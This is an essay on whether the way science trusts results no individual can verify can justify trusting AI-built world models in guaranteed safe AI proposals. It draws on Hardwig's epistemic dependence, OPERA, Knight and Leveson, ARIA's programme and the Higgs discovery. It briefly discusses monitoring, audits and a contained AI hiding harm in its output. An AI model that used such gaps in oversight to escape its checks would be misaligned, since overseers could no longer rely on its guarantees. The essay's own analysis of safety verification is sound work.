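# Scientific practice as a model for trusting theories no individual can verify

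## How science relies on results that no one person can check

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that would require an AI system to have a mathematical guarantee of safety before anyone used it. The guarantee would rest on a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. For a system that works in hospitals or runs a power grid, this description would be enormous. AI would probably write much of it, and no person could verify it from end to end. Some advocates reply that science is already in this position. Physicists rely on theories and measurements that none of them could verify alone, and they do so reasonably, because other people repeat experiments, test predictions and look for mistakes. Whether people can trust an AI-built world model in the same way depends on what makes trust in science reasonable.

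### Knowing through other people

Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when people rely on what others have established because they cannot check it themselves. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) started the current discussion with a list of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He had no evidence for any of them. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one belief, but a lifetime would be too short to collect it for all of them.

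Hardwig considers two people, A and B, where only A has evidence for a claim. B has good reasons to believe that A has this evidence, such as knowing that A trained in the field and did the necessary work. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too. These reasons are unusual because they are about A and don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. B can look into A's reputation, but only by asking other experts, which makes the chain of dependence longer, and that chain must still end with someone who has the evidence.

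Experts rely on others for most of their own field, just as laypeople do. Hardwig's example was a 1983 paper with 99 authors on charmed particles, short-lived particles that physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center produced by sending a beam of high-energy photons into a bubble chamber. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through 2.5 million pictures, measured 300,000 events and ended with 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus.

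Hardwig argued that when no one person can check a result, either individuals can know it "vicariously", without holding the evidence, or only the community knows it. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report an objection from philosophers who reject this choice. These critics argue that an individual usually has indirect evidence: several people confirm the same report, the experts seem sincere and competent, and their past predictions came true. Miller has answered that scientists quite often announce discoveries on defective evidence. Someone who hears such an announcement may have just as much indirect evidence as someone who hears a sound one, yet only the second person gains knowledge, so Miller concludes that the justification must lie with whoever did the work. This reply helps settle what counts as "knowledge", but the objection matters more in practice,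 because users of an unverifiable model could have only this kind of indirect evidence.

No physicist could vouch for the whole charm experiment, but a physicist or an engineer could vouch for each part. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, describes this kind of dependence with terms from the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is translucent when the scientist has the expertise to do the colleague's work but took no part in it, and opaque when the scientist lacks that expertise. In both cases, some person is competent to judge the work. By contrast, an AI might write parts of a world model that no human is competent to judge. Hardwig's argument does not cover those parts unless an AI can be the one who holds the evidence.

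Understanding a theory, verifying it, and having good grounds to rely on it are different things. Understanding a theory means grasping what it states and how its explanations work. Verifying it means going through the evidence or the derivation and finding that it holds. Good grounds for relying on it can come from elsewhere, such as the record of the people or methods that produced it. Hardwig imagined hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle. He could look up the physicist's credentials and have excellent grounds for accepting the statement without knowing what a quark is. A physicist at another laboratory could understand the charm paper without having verified any of it. A clerk with a calculator can verify the sums in a tide table and know nothing about tides. So even if nobody would understand an AI-built world model, that alone is not a reason against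 relying on it.

Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991. By Rolin's account, he now held that B's confidence in A is only as good as A's character. A must be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge. A scientist who fears exposure also has a selfish reason to be accurate, but Hardwig thought such incentives could reduce the need for character and never remove it, because "there are no 'people-proof' institutions".

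Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, uses "trust" in a strong sense, following the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing it from reliance. A colleague can betray our trust, but if a thermometer fails, we are only disappointed. Trust is therefore appropriate only towards those who can answer for what they do, which in Koskinen's view excludes AI. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes the two differently and argues that science can manage with reliance, by which he means assuming that a colleague is able to give well-founded reports and tries to. A baseball manager relies on a hitter in much the same way, even though the hitter will miss more often than not.

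### Replication, prediction and criticism

Direct checking accounts for less of the confidence in science than people tend to think. Hardwig observed that scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it looks fishy. Rolin explains that double-checking is expensive, delays other projects, and earns little credit because science values novelty. However, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study requested by the US Congress, many scientists repeat an earlier result as part of a follow-on experiment and never report the repetition separately.

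The National Academies distinguish two ways of repeating a study. Reproduction reruns the original analysis on the original data with the original code. It exposes missing steps, copying errors and numbers that do not follow from the data. In a number of systematic efforts, more than half of the attempts at reproduction failed, mainly because researchers had left out details of their data, code or procedure. But a bug in the code will give the same wrong answer on every run. In a replication, researchers collect new data on the same question, which can expose a fluke, a peculiarity of one sample or laboratory, or fabricated data. Replication is poor at exposing a mistake in method that both studies share. If a certain make of thermometer reads two degrees high, every laboratory that uses one will confirm the others' results. The National Academies therefore warn that a successful replication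 does not guarantee that the original result was correct. A single failed replication does not refute the result either, since the failure may be due to variables that nobody could control or to poor work in the second study.

Prediction tests a theory against something its builders had not seen when they built it, so it can expose a theory that fits past data only because someone adjusted it to fit. It also suits models that nobody can follow, because the tester only needs to know what the model forecast and what happened. But a theory that has predicted well may still fail where nobody has tested it. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to work out, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, where an unseen planet must be, and observers found Neptune close to the spot. He later applied the same reasoning to a small irregularity in the orbit of Mercury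 and predicted another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Newton's theory was slightly wrong that close to the Sun, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915. Roush (2012) writes in *Fallibility and Authority* that eminently successful theories with the best available evidence behind them might be "not just incomplete but wrong". The error about Mercury was harmless, but a safety guarantee needs its world model to be right about rare and unprecedented situations, for which there is no record of past predictions.

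In institutional criticism, reviewers, editors, rival groups and conference audiences look for faults in an argument. They can find problems that repetition and prediction miss, such as an alternative explanation that nobody considered, or an assumption so familiar that anyone who repeated the study would make it again. Hardwig thought that bias does less harm among peers than between experts and laypeople, because peers can test one another's arguments instead of simply accepting them. This applies more to arguments than to data, since reviewers see a manuscript but seldom the laboratory. Rolin cites the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold's point that peer review is meant to ensure that published work is significant, original, well argued and clear, not to audit every stage of the research. A careful fraud can get through, and so can a mistake that a whole field shares, since the critics had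 the same training as the people they criticise. Philosophers of science have therefore attached conditions to agreement among scientists. Helen Longino asks that it come out of an open exchange in which critics get a response. Boaz Miller gives more credit to a consensus when varied lines of evidence agree and the people who reach it are socially diverse.

### Why the checks must fail separately

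Every one of these checks has gaps, so the protection comes from using several, and only if the gaps lie in different places. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they are independent, the second catches nine in ten of the errors that got past the first, and 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If both miss the same errors, 10% get past both and the second check has added nothing. In general,

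$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

and everything turns on the last factor. If the second check misses half of what the first one missed, 5% of errors survive, five times the figure for independent checks. Yet each check would still look 90% effective to anyone who tested it alone.

Physicists faced the problem in September 2011, when CERN (2011) announced that the OPERA experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy had measured neutrinos apparently travelling 20 parts per million faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory 730 km away near Geneva, and the measurement was based on more than 15,000 events. The team had found no fault in months of cross-checks and asked other physicists to look for one. In November it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN, which fixed the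 departure time more precisely, and some 20 new events showed the same anomaly. The repeat ruled out one source of error but not a fault in OPERA's own timing system, which both measurements used.

In February 2012, the OPERA team reported a suspect optical fibre connector between the external GPS signal and its master clock. In March, ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with independent timing, reported seven neutrinos from the same beam, all consistent with the speed of light. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, agreed with that result, and CERN attributed the anomaly to a faulty part of OPERA's fibre-optic timing system. Engineers call this a common-cause error, a single fault that makes several checks fail at once. Collecting more data with the same timing system had not exposed the fault, so the seven independently timed neutrinos were stronger evidence than the 15,000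 timed with that system.

People who work separately and share no equipment can also make the same mistakes. Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having different people write separate versions and combining the versions' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the scheme's assumption that programs written independently fail independently. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every program on the same million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

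*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, compares these figures with results from a new version of the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus. They had AI coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs to the same specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The AI-written programs had lower error rates than the students' programs, but they also failed together more often than independent programs would, even though they came from several vendors. They failed together 426 times in Pascal and 424 times in Rust, where independence would give 6 for each language, and 424 times in Python, where it would give 57. It is hard to tell from this whether AI agents share more mistakes than people do, because their joint failures ranged from about seven to about seventy times the number expected under independence, while the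 students' were about ten times the expected number.

The near-identical counts in three languages may mean that the programs went wrong on the same few features of the task. Researchers have long suspected the shared specification of causing such errors, although The Shape of Code says its author knows of no published study that tests the idea. If they are right, somebody would have had to check the specification, and adding more programmers, human or AI, would not have helped.

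## The argument from science in proposals for provably safe AI

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI would leave much of the work to AI and have people check the assumptions that the rest depends on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, introduced the name. It argues that testing alone cannot justify using powerful AI in critical settings, because testers may miss the dangerous cases.

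A guaranteed safe system has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model describes how power flows and equipment respond when the AI opens a switch or requests more output from a power station. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. It might require the chance of a blackout in more than 10,000 homes to stay below one in a thousand per year. The verifier has to show, by a proof or by a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

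Without a world model, a proof could only cover how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. It could show that an AI controlling a power grid never sends two contradictory commands, but not that its commands never black out a town, because that depends on the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore say that people must be able to trust the world model and ideally understand it. They don't require people to understand the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that nobody can follow. People would only need to understand that program.

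The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the AI's design. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates explicit models of cause and effect. People test it by checking how much credence it gives to particular human-made models. |
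| 3 | One or more explicit models of cause and effect, perhaps made with AI, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world. |

At level 4, a simple model is "sound" if it allows everything that the detailed physics allows. For example, a model that gives a transformer a single range of temperatures is sound if the true temperature can never leave that range. One system can also mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it.

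### Comparing the model with science, or auditing all of it

At level 2, scientists check whether the AI assigns a high enough probability to theories they already have, such as a published model of how an infection spreads, without reading the AI's whole model. This can show that the AI has missed or misinterpreted known science. It reveals little about subjects on which people have no good model, where the AI's contribution would matter most. An AI that learned from the scientific literature could also pass by repeating it, including its mistakes. Where the accepted theory is slightly wrong, as Newton's was about Mercury's orbit, a model that shares the error may score better than one that corrects it.

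Level 3 requires human experts to audit the entire model, which is much closer to how physicists and engineers could vouch for each part of the charm experiment. A language model could write the world model as a program, and the same program might count as level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited it. The definition of level 3 does not specify how many errors an audit may miss.

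Bengio has proposed a variant called Scientist AI, which would look for theories that explain the data and answer questions about what they predict, without pursuing goals of its own. It would keep many rival theories in play and estimate the probability of each theory $T$ given the data $D$. The probability that an action does harm is then an average over the theories:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, T)$$

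Suppose the AI assigns 97% probability to theories on which two drugs are harmless together, and 3% to theories on which the combination harms half of all patients. The estimated risk of harm is 1.5% (0.03 × 0.5), so a safeguard with a 1% limit would block the prescription even though the AI rates the combination as probably harmless.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a rich set of theories, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more training. They place the approach at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes further checks. To keep the theories readable, they suggest requiring that an AI can translate each one into ordinary language and back with little loss. The method's caution depends on the candidates including the right theory or one that gives the same warning. If a single network proposes and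 weighs all the theories, a gap in what it has learned could affect all of them at once.

### Short theories and incomprehensible proofs

David Dalrymple, a lead author of the paper and better known as davidad, also designed a programme to put the idea into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple wrote that teams of humans must audit the mathematical models before anyone can treat them as the truth about what might happen. The modelling language therefore had to suit people as well as machines. AI would help experts write the models by extracting equations from scientific papers, cleaning data and discussing parts of a model in threads, much as programmers review one another's code. The AI systems might hold these discussions with people or "potentially with each other", in which case AI would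 also supply some of the criticism. Dalrymple aimed for world-model levels 2 to 4, which include models that people have tested but not fully audited.

Dalrymple returned to the comparison with science in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. The host, Nathan Labenz, said that relying on a world model seemed only to move his uncertainty elsewhere. Dalrymple answered that a world model is easier to trust than a complicated AI system because correct scientific theories tend to be short. Scientists have preferred simple explanations for hundreds of years, and the preference has served them well. Physicists have also tested their theories at energies and distances far beyond any that affect a power grid or a factory. Dalrymple concluded that humanity more or less has the right scientific models for its own infrastructure, although not all of them are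 in a form that a computer can use. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, could audit the written assumptions and assemble a model that can rule out some outcomes.

He does not expect the same simplicity from engineering. A graphics chip has billions of components, and no short description covers them all. He said the best solutions to large problems will probably be too complex for anyone to understand, and so will the proofs that they work. But each proof would rest on assumptions that the scientific community as a whole could just about understand. The proof would show that if the science is true, the probability of some bad event is small.

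This does not require anyone to predict the future in detail. Dalrymple complained that people mistake a world model for a simulator, when its job is to answer questions such as whether the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. A weight on a spring shows the difference. If the weight has mass $m$, speed $v$ and distance $x$ from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness $k$, then without friction the total energy stays constant:

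$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

Since neither term can be negative, $|x|$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. This limit holds for all future times, and nobody has to calculate the weight's position at any of them. Neural networks could help in harder cases, for instance by proposing a solution to the equations of fluid flow. A proof would then have to show that the network's error is small, so people would not need to trust the network itself.

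The claim about simplicity is convincing for physical laws, but a world model also needs facts about particular places and machines. The equations for power flow fit on a page, but a list of every line, transformer and solar panel in a national grid is much longer and changes every week. Dalrymple listed keeping network models up to date with new rooftop solar panels among the problems the programme might tackle. Neither the preference for simple theories nor the precision of particle physics helps to find errors in such a list. Engineers also predict how a transformer will behave by using approximations that suit the job and adjusting them to measurements, rather than by deriving its behaviour from particle physics. An auditor would have to judge each approximation separately. In biology and medicine, even the general theories are often long.

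### The programme today

No one has yet built a world model of the kind Dalrymple described. In November 2025 he dropped the plan to fund a dedicated team to develop the programme's machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million earmarked for this work to tools for modelling and proof.

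Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in total and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. It has cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications such as energy and supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

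Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a thesis of several hundred pages, setting out the mathematics for large world models, would come out in September 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. In *Funded projects*, ARIA still describes a "dissertation-length" definition of the modelling languages as something its researchers intend to produce. Dalrymple still thinks the approach is technically feasible, but he no longer expects governments and companies to wait for it. He now puts more hope in groups of well-behaved AI systems that can prove things to one another.

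Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 keeps the emphasis on audit. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these carefully. She wants tools that draw auditors' attention to unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If they work, a small team of people could supervise and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. Such a team would be far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of scientists in Dalrymple's interview. In a large scientific community, someone outside the original group may notice what its members overlooked. A small team whose tools select what it sees is less likely to catch such oversights, especially if the tools run on the same AI that wrote the model.

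### The argument step by step

Advocates have not set out the comparison with science as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. A safety guarantee is only as trustworthy as the world model behind it.
2. A world model for a complicated setting will be too large for any one person to verify.
3. People reasonably rely on scientific theories that no one person can verify, because scientists divide up the checking and the theories keep passing their tests.
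4. The assumptions of a world model can be short scientific theories, which experts can divide among themselves and audit with help from AI.
5. A simple program can check the proofs that start from those assumptions, even if no person understands them.
6. This checking is strong enough for the guarantee that the developers claim.

If all six are true, people can reasonably rely on the guarantee although none of them can verify the world model.

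The 2024 paper states that a guarantee depends on its world model. Dalrymple made the claims about short theories, shared audits and incomprehensible proofs in the interview, and the number of auditors he mentioned implies that one person could not do the audit alone. He also appealed to the long success of science. The explanation of that success in premise 3 was added from the philosophy of science. Dalrymple and Ammann write far more about audit and simplicity than about replication. Monitoring is the part of their proposals closest to the repeated testing of a theory. While the AI is at work, a separate system compares observations with the world model and raises an alarm if they disagree. This can reveal a faulty model, but only after the AI has started to act on it.

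Premise 6 is also an addition, and here a safety guarantee requires more than science usually does. Scientists can reasonably accept a theory that has a 5% chance of being wrong, since they can correct it later. But a developer who promises less than one disaster in a million years of operation cannot use a model with a 5% chance of being wrong about disasters. Dalrymple and colleagues partly recognise this when they say uncertainty about the world model should weaken the guarantee.

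### How small the model's error must be

They give a simple formula for the effect. Suppose a proof shows that a system will stay safe for $n$ steps according to its world model, and the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of going wrong at each step. Then

$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) \geq (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The model is correct for one step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for two steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and so on. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the system stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The true probability may be higher, since a system can stay safe by luck when its model is wrong.

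For a grid controller that acts once a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours. A year has 525,600 such steps, over which the same $\varepsilon$ guarantees practically nothing. To guarantee 99% safety for a year, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about two in 100 million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could deploy an AI for a limited period and verify it again before it continues. This makes each guarantee easier to prove, but the risk still adds up from one period to the next unless people use the breaks to find and correct errors in the model.

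The formula does not specify how to find $\varepsilon$. One way is to test the system. After $N$ steps without an error, statisticians can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/N$. Establishing an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 would therefore take 30,000 error-free steps, or three weeks for the grid controller. Establishing the $\varepsilon$ needed for a 99% guarantee over a year would take about 300 years. The result would also hold only while conditions stayed the same. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles suggest a self-driving car has a low failure rate, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues want more than tests because of limits like these, and an $\varepsilon$ that came only from tests would have the same limits.

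Physical theory can supply a very small $\varepsilon$ for simple, well-measured equipment. For everything else, developers would probably have to use the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty or the auditors' judgement, and neither has a track record on models of this size.

Some errors are also present from the start, rather than adding a small new risk at every step. A model may lack an important mechanism, just as the timing fault in the OPERA experiment was present in both rounds of measurements. A 5% chance of such an omission lowers the guarantee for 1,000 steps from about 90% to 86% (0.95 × 0.905), and reducing the error per step cannot raise it above 95%.

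### What auditors would have to check

Dividing a model among experts makes the audit possible, but leaves none of them responsible for checking how the parts work together. If a world model had 1,000 modules, each small enough for one specialist to audit in a week, auditing them separately would take a little over 20 person-years, compared with about 100 for the charm experiment. But two modules that are each correct may still not fit together, and 1,000 modules form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). At one hour per pair, checking the fit would take about 280 person-years. There are also about 166 million groups of three that might need checking.

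In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported thruster force in American units while another team's expected metric ones. A good modelling language would catch that mistake automatically. For more complicated connections, Dalrymple mentioned assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each module has stated assumptions about its surroundings and guarantees that hold if those assumptions are met. A power-line module might guarantee that its lines stay up if winds stay below 40 metres per second. A program can then check whether the weather module guarantees winds below that speed. Most modules would not be connected to one another. If each of 1,000 modules were connected to ten others, 5,000 connections would need checking instead of 499,500.

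Someone still has to decide which modules are connected. Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown during an epidemic, which links two fields because it changes the demand for electricity. An epidemiologist could approve the epidemic module and an engineer the grid module without either of them noticing that the link was missing. A program that compares stated assumptions would not detect the omission either, because nobody had stated anything about the link. Dalrymple also warns that bias in the overall structure of a model, such as a model of crime, can go unnoticed even if every part is open to view.

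Auditors will miss errors inside modules too. If each module has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and auditors find nine errors out of ten, each module still has about a 0.1% chance of containing one after the audit. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 modules are free of them is about 37%. Many of the remaining errors may be harmless for a given purpose, but somebody would need to know which ones. A second audit would find fewer of the remaining errors if its auditors relied on the same AI assistant as the first group.

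### From symbols to the world

Some engineers reject the proposal for a more basic reason. They argue that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. When NASA's engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, they proved things about the computer's logic but nothing about the parachute, the dust or the landing as a whole. Even the successes that advocates cite have the same limit. Ammann points to seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter. The proof covers only the software, so the helicopter could still crash for many other reasons.

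The gap is widest in biology. The applications Dalrymple and colleagues list include an AI that diagnoses patients, which would need a model of the human body, and one that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In 2022, an advanced whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a stripped-down genome. Advocates can answer that a proof needs limits, not a simulation, as with the weight on the spring. But that limit came from a conservation law, and biologists have no comparable law that limits how much harm a new genetic sequence can do.

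People are at least as hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and note that an accurate one would itself amount to a general AI. Their solution is a nondeterministic model, which lists a range of things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. For a self-driving car, the model could allow any pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres per second. Someone standing two metres from the lane could then step into it in 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than nine metres. The proof would not depend on guessing what the pedestrian wants, but the car would have to slow down near every busy pavement.

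The same method could rule out every answer from an AI that talks to people, because a user might do something terrible after reading any of them. Dalrymple proposes specifications that count only the harm an AI adds compared with doing nothing. This solves part of the problem, but the model must then predict what the user would have done without the answer, which again requires a theory of human behaviour.

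Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI's model might be unreadable, and a safety proof must cover everything that could go wrong, whereas a planner only has to find one course of action that works. The other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because regulators and outside experts can challenge assumptions they can read. Such challenges would be the closest thing in these proposals to the open criticism that science relies on. Still, an explicit assumption may be just as inaccurate as a hidden one, and a quantitative guarantee has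 to account for the size of the error.

Narrower uses avoid more of the difficulty. Dalrymple wanted the programme to begin with problems that are "known in principle", where scientists already agree on how things work, measurements are available and the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. He told The Cognitive Revolution that to protect people from engineered diseases, he would verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks rather than try to prove a genetic sequence harmless. He estimated that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough to allow only one correct answer, which would leave a contained AI no room to hide anything harmful in it.

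In such cases the scientific models are old, and many people have tested them for other purposes. The comparison with science is most plausible here, because the AI adds designs and proofs but little new theory. Ammann also hopes to extend the methods to climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy, where the causes are less certain. She says verification in these fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about the world, and only observations can show whether it is.

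## The Higgs boson: a discovery checked by two large teams

The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 is probably the best example for comparing AI-built world models with science. Two teams, each of about 3,000 people, announced the same new particle, and no member of either team could have verified the whole result alone. Other physicists still accepted it, and later measurements have confirmed it.

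### A prediction with one number missing

In 1964 several theorists, including François Englert, Robert Brout and Peter Higgs, proposed that a field filling all of space gives elementary particles their mass. If they were right, a particle associated with the field also had to exist. This particle, the Higgs boson, became part of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and every force between them except gravity.

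The theory did not predict the particle's mass, but for any given mass, physicists could calculate how often colliding protons would produce a Higgs boson and what it would decay into. By 2012 they had few masses left to search. In *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, the CMS Collaboration (2012) noted that an earlier collider had ruled out masses below 114.4 GeV, and that precise measurements of other particles implied a mass below 152 GeV if the theory was right. (One GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is slightly more than the mass of a proton.) If a thorough search of this range had found nothing, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

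### Two detectors and many specialists

CMS and its rival ATLAS stand at different points on the ring of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre accelerator near Geneva. Both record the products of proton collisions, but their designs differ. *Observation of a New Particle* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) describes how photons and electrons deposit their energy in liquid argon in ATLAS. Three large air-core magnets bend the paths of muons, heavier relatives of the electron. CMS instead uses 75,848 lead tungstate crystals and one large solenoid magnet, with muon detectors set into the surrounding steel. If the CMS team misjudged its crystals or its magnetic field, the mistake would not affect ATLAS.

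A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so physicists have to infer it from what it leaves behind. Sometimes it turns into two photons. If their energies are $E_1$ and $E_2$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the particle they came from had the mass

$$m = \sqrt{2E_1E_2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

Two photons of 62.5 GeV each, flying in opposite directions, point to a particle of 125 GeV. Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of photons, but the masses calculated from those pairs are spread smoothly over a wide range. On a graph of these masses, a new particle appears as a narrow bump on a smooth curve.

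Crystal experts and statisticians might have known little about each other's work, but both groups could test the whole chain on particles whose properties they already knew. Earlier experiments had measured the Z boson's mass, 91.19 GeV, to about 20 parts per million. CMS calibrated its photon energies using Z bosons that decayed into electrons. It added an uncertainty for the differences between electrons and photons and for extrapolating from 91 to 125 GeV.

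Each analysis also went through internal review. Members who had not worked on it questioned those who had, and the whole collaboration could comment before the paper went to a journal. Unlike most journal referees, these reviewers could access the data and the code.

### Fixing the method before seeing the answer

Analysts make hundreds of choices, such as how much energy a photon needs before they count it. If they can see how each choice changes the bump, they may unintentionally favour choices that enlarge it. Blind analysis prevents this by requiring analysts to fix their methods before they look at the data that could contain the signal.

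In 2011 both teams saw modest surpluses of events between 124 and 126 GeV. Before examining the 2012 data, CMS formally approved and fixed its selection rules. ATLAS froze its rules for decays into two photons and for decays into four electrons or muons. For decays into two W bosons, ATLAS hid the region it was searching until its predictions matched the data in control samples, which consist mostly of background events. These precautions made the 2011 surpluses a prediction that the 2012 data could contradict.

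CMS selected its photon pairs with a machine-learning method that combines many yes-or-no rules. It also ran a simpler analysis with criteria set by hand. The machine-learning method was 15% more sensitive, but the simpler analysis found the same surplus, so nobody had to rely on the learned rules to believe the surplus was there.

### What five sigma means

Physicists express the strength of such a surplus in standard deviations, or sigma. By convention they claim a discovery only at five sigma, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million:

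$$P(\text{surplus at least this large} \mid \text{no new particle}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

This is the probability that ordinary background would produce such a surplus by chance, not the probability that the discovery is mistaken, and it holds only if the physicists have modelled the background and their equipment correctly.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Mass in GeV, with statistical and systematic uncertainty | 126.0 ± 0.4 ± 0.4 | 125.3 ± 0.4 ± 0.5 |
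| Significance expected for a Standard Model Higgs boson | 4.9 sigma | 5.8 sigma |
| Significance found at the best-fitting mass (local) | 5.9 sigma, or 1 in 590 million | 5.0 sigma, or 1 in 3.5 million |
| Significance after allowing for the range searched (global) | 5.1 sigma, or 1 in 6 million | 4.5 to 4.6 sigma, or 1 in 290,000 to 1 in 470,000 |

The global figures are lower because a team that searches many masses has many chances to find a fluke. ATLAS searched from 110 to 600 GeV, which made a fluke about a hundred times more likely. By this stricter measure, CMS alone fell short of five sigma. But nothing would have made a fluke in CMS appear near the bump that ATLAS saw, and the two measured masses differ by less than their combined uncertainty.

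CMS also reported evidence that weakened its case. It searched for five kinds of decay, and the three most sensitive together gave 5.1 sigma. The other two showed almost no surplus, and including them lowered the combined figure to 5.0. A team that chose its decays after seeing the results could have left those two out.

The threshold is high because physicists look in so many places. In December 2015 both teams reported a surplus of photon pairs near 750 GeV, well short of five sigma. It disappeared when they collected more data.

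The second detector gave more protection against equipment faults than the statistical threshold did. Suppose each detector had a 1% chance of a hidden fault that could create a false bump. With one detector, the chance of a false discovery would be about 1 in 100, however many sigma the analysts calculated. With two, both would need a fault, and the false bumps would have to appear at the same mass. If the chance of that match is 1 in 10, the chance of a false discovery falls to 1 in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1). These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only for faults that the detectors do not share.

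### What the two teams shared

ATLAS and CMS used the same accelerator. They took their predictions for the Higgs boson from the same handbooks, simulated collisions with several of the same programs, and both used Geant to simulate how particles pass through a detector. They also developed their statistical method together. This sharing makes their results less independent of each other, as it does for climate models that share code.

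A bug in the shared software could hardly have created the bump in photon pairs, because both teams estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to real data. The analysis of decays into four electrons or muons depended more on shared theory. CMS found nine events near the bump where it expected 3.8 from background, and most of that estimate came from simulation. An error in the shared calculations could also have misled both teams about how many Higgs bosons to expect, and therefore about whether the new particle was the one in the Standard Model. Both teams announced a new particle consistent with the Standard Model's Higgs boson and said that identifying it properly would take more data.

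Two experiments at the Tevatron, a collider at the American laboratory Fermilab, had also found some evidence in the form of a broad surplus of events between 120 and 135 GeV. Its combined strength at 125 GeV was only 2.8 sigma, but it was independent of the LHC.

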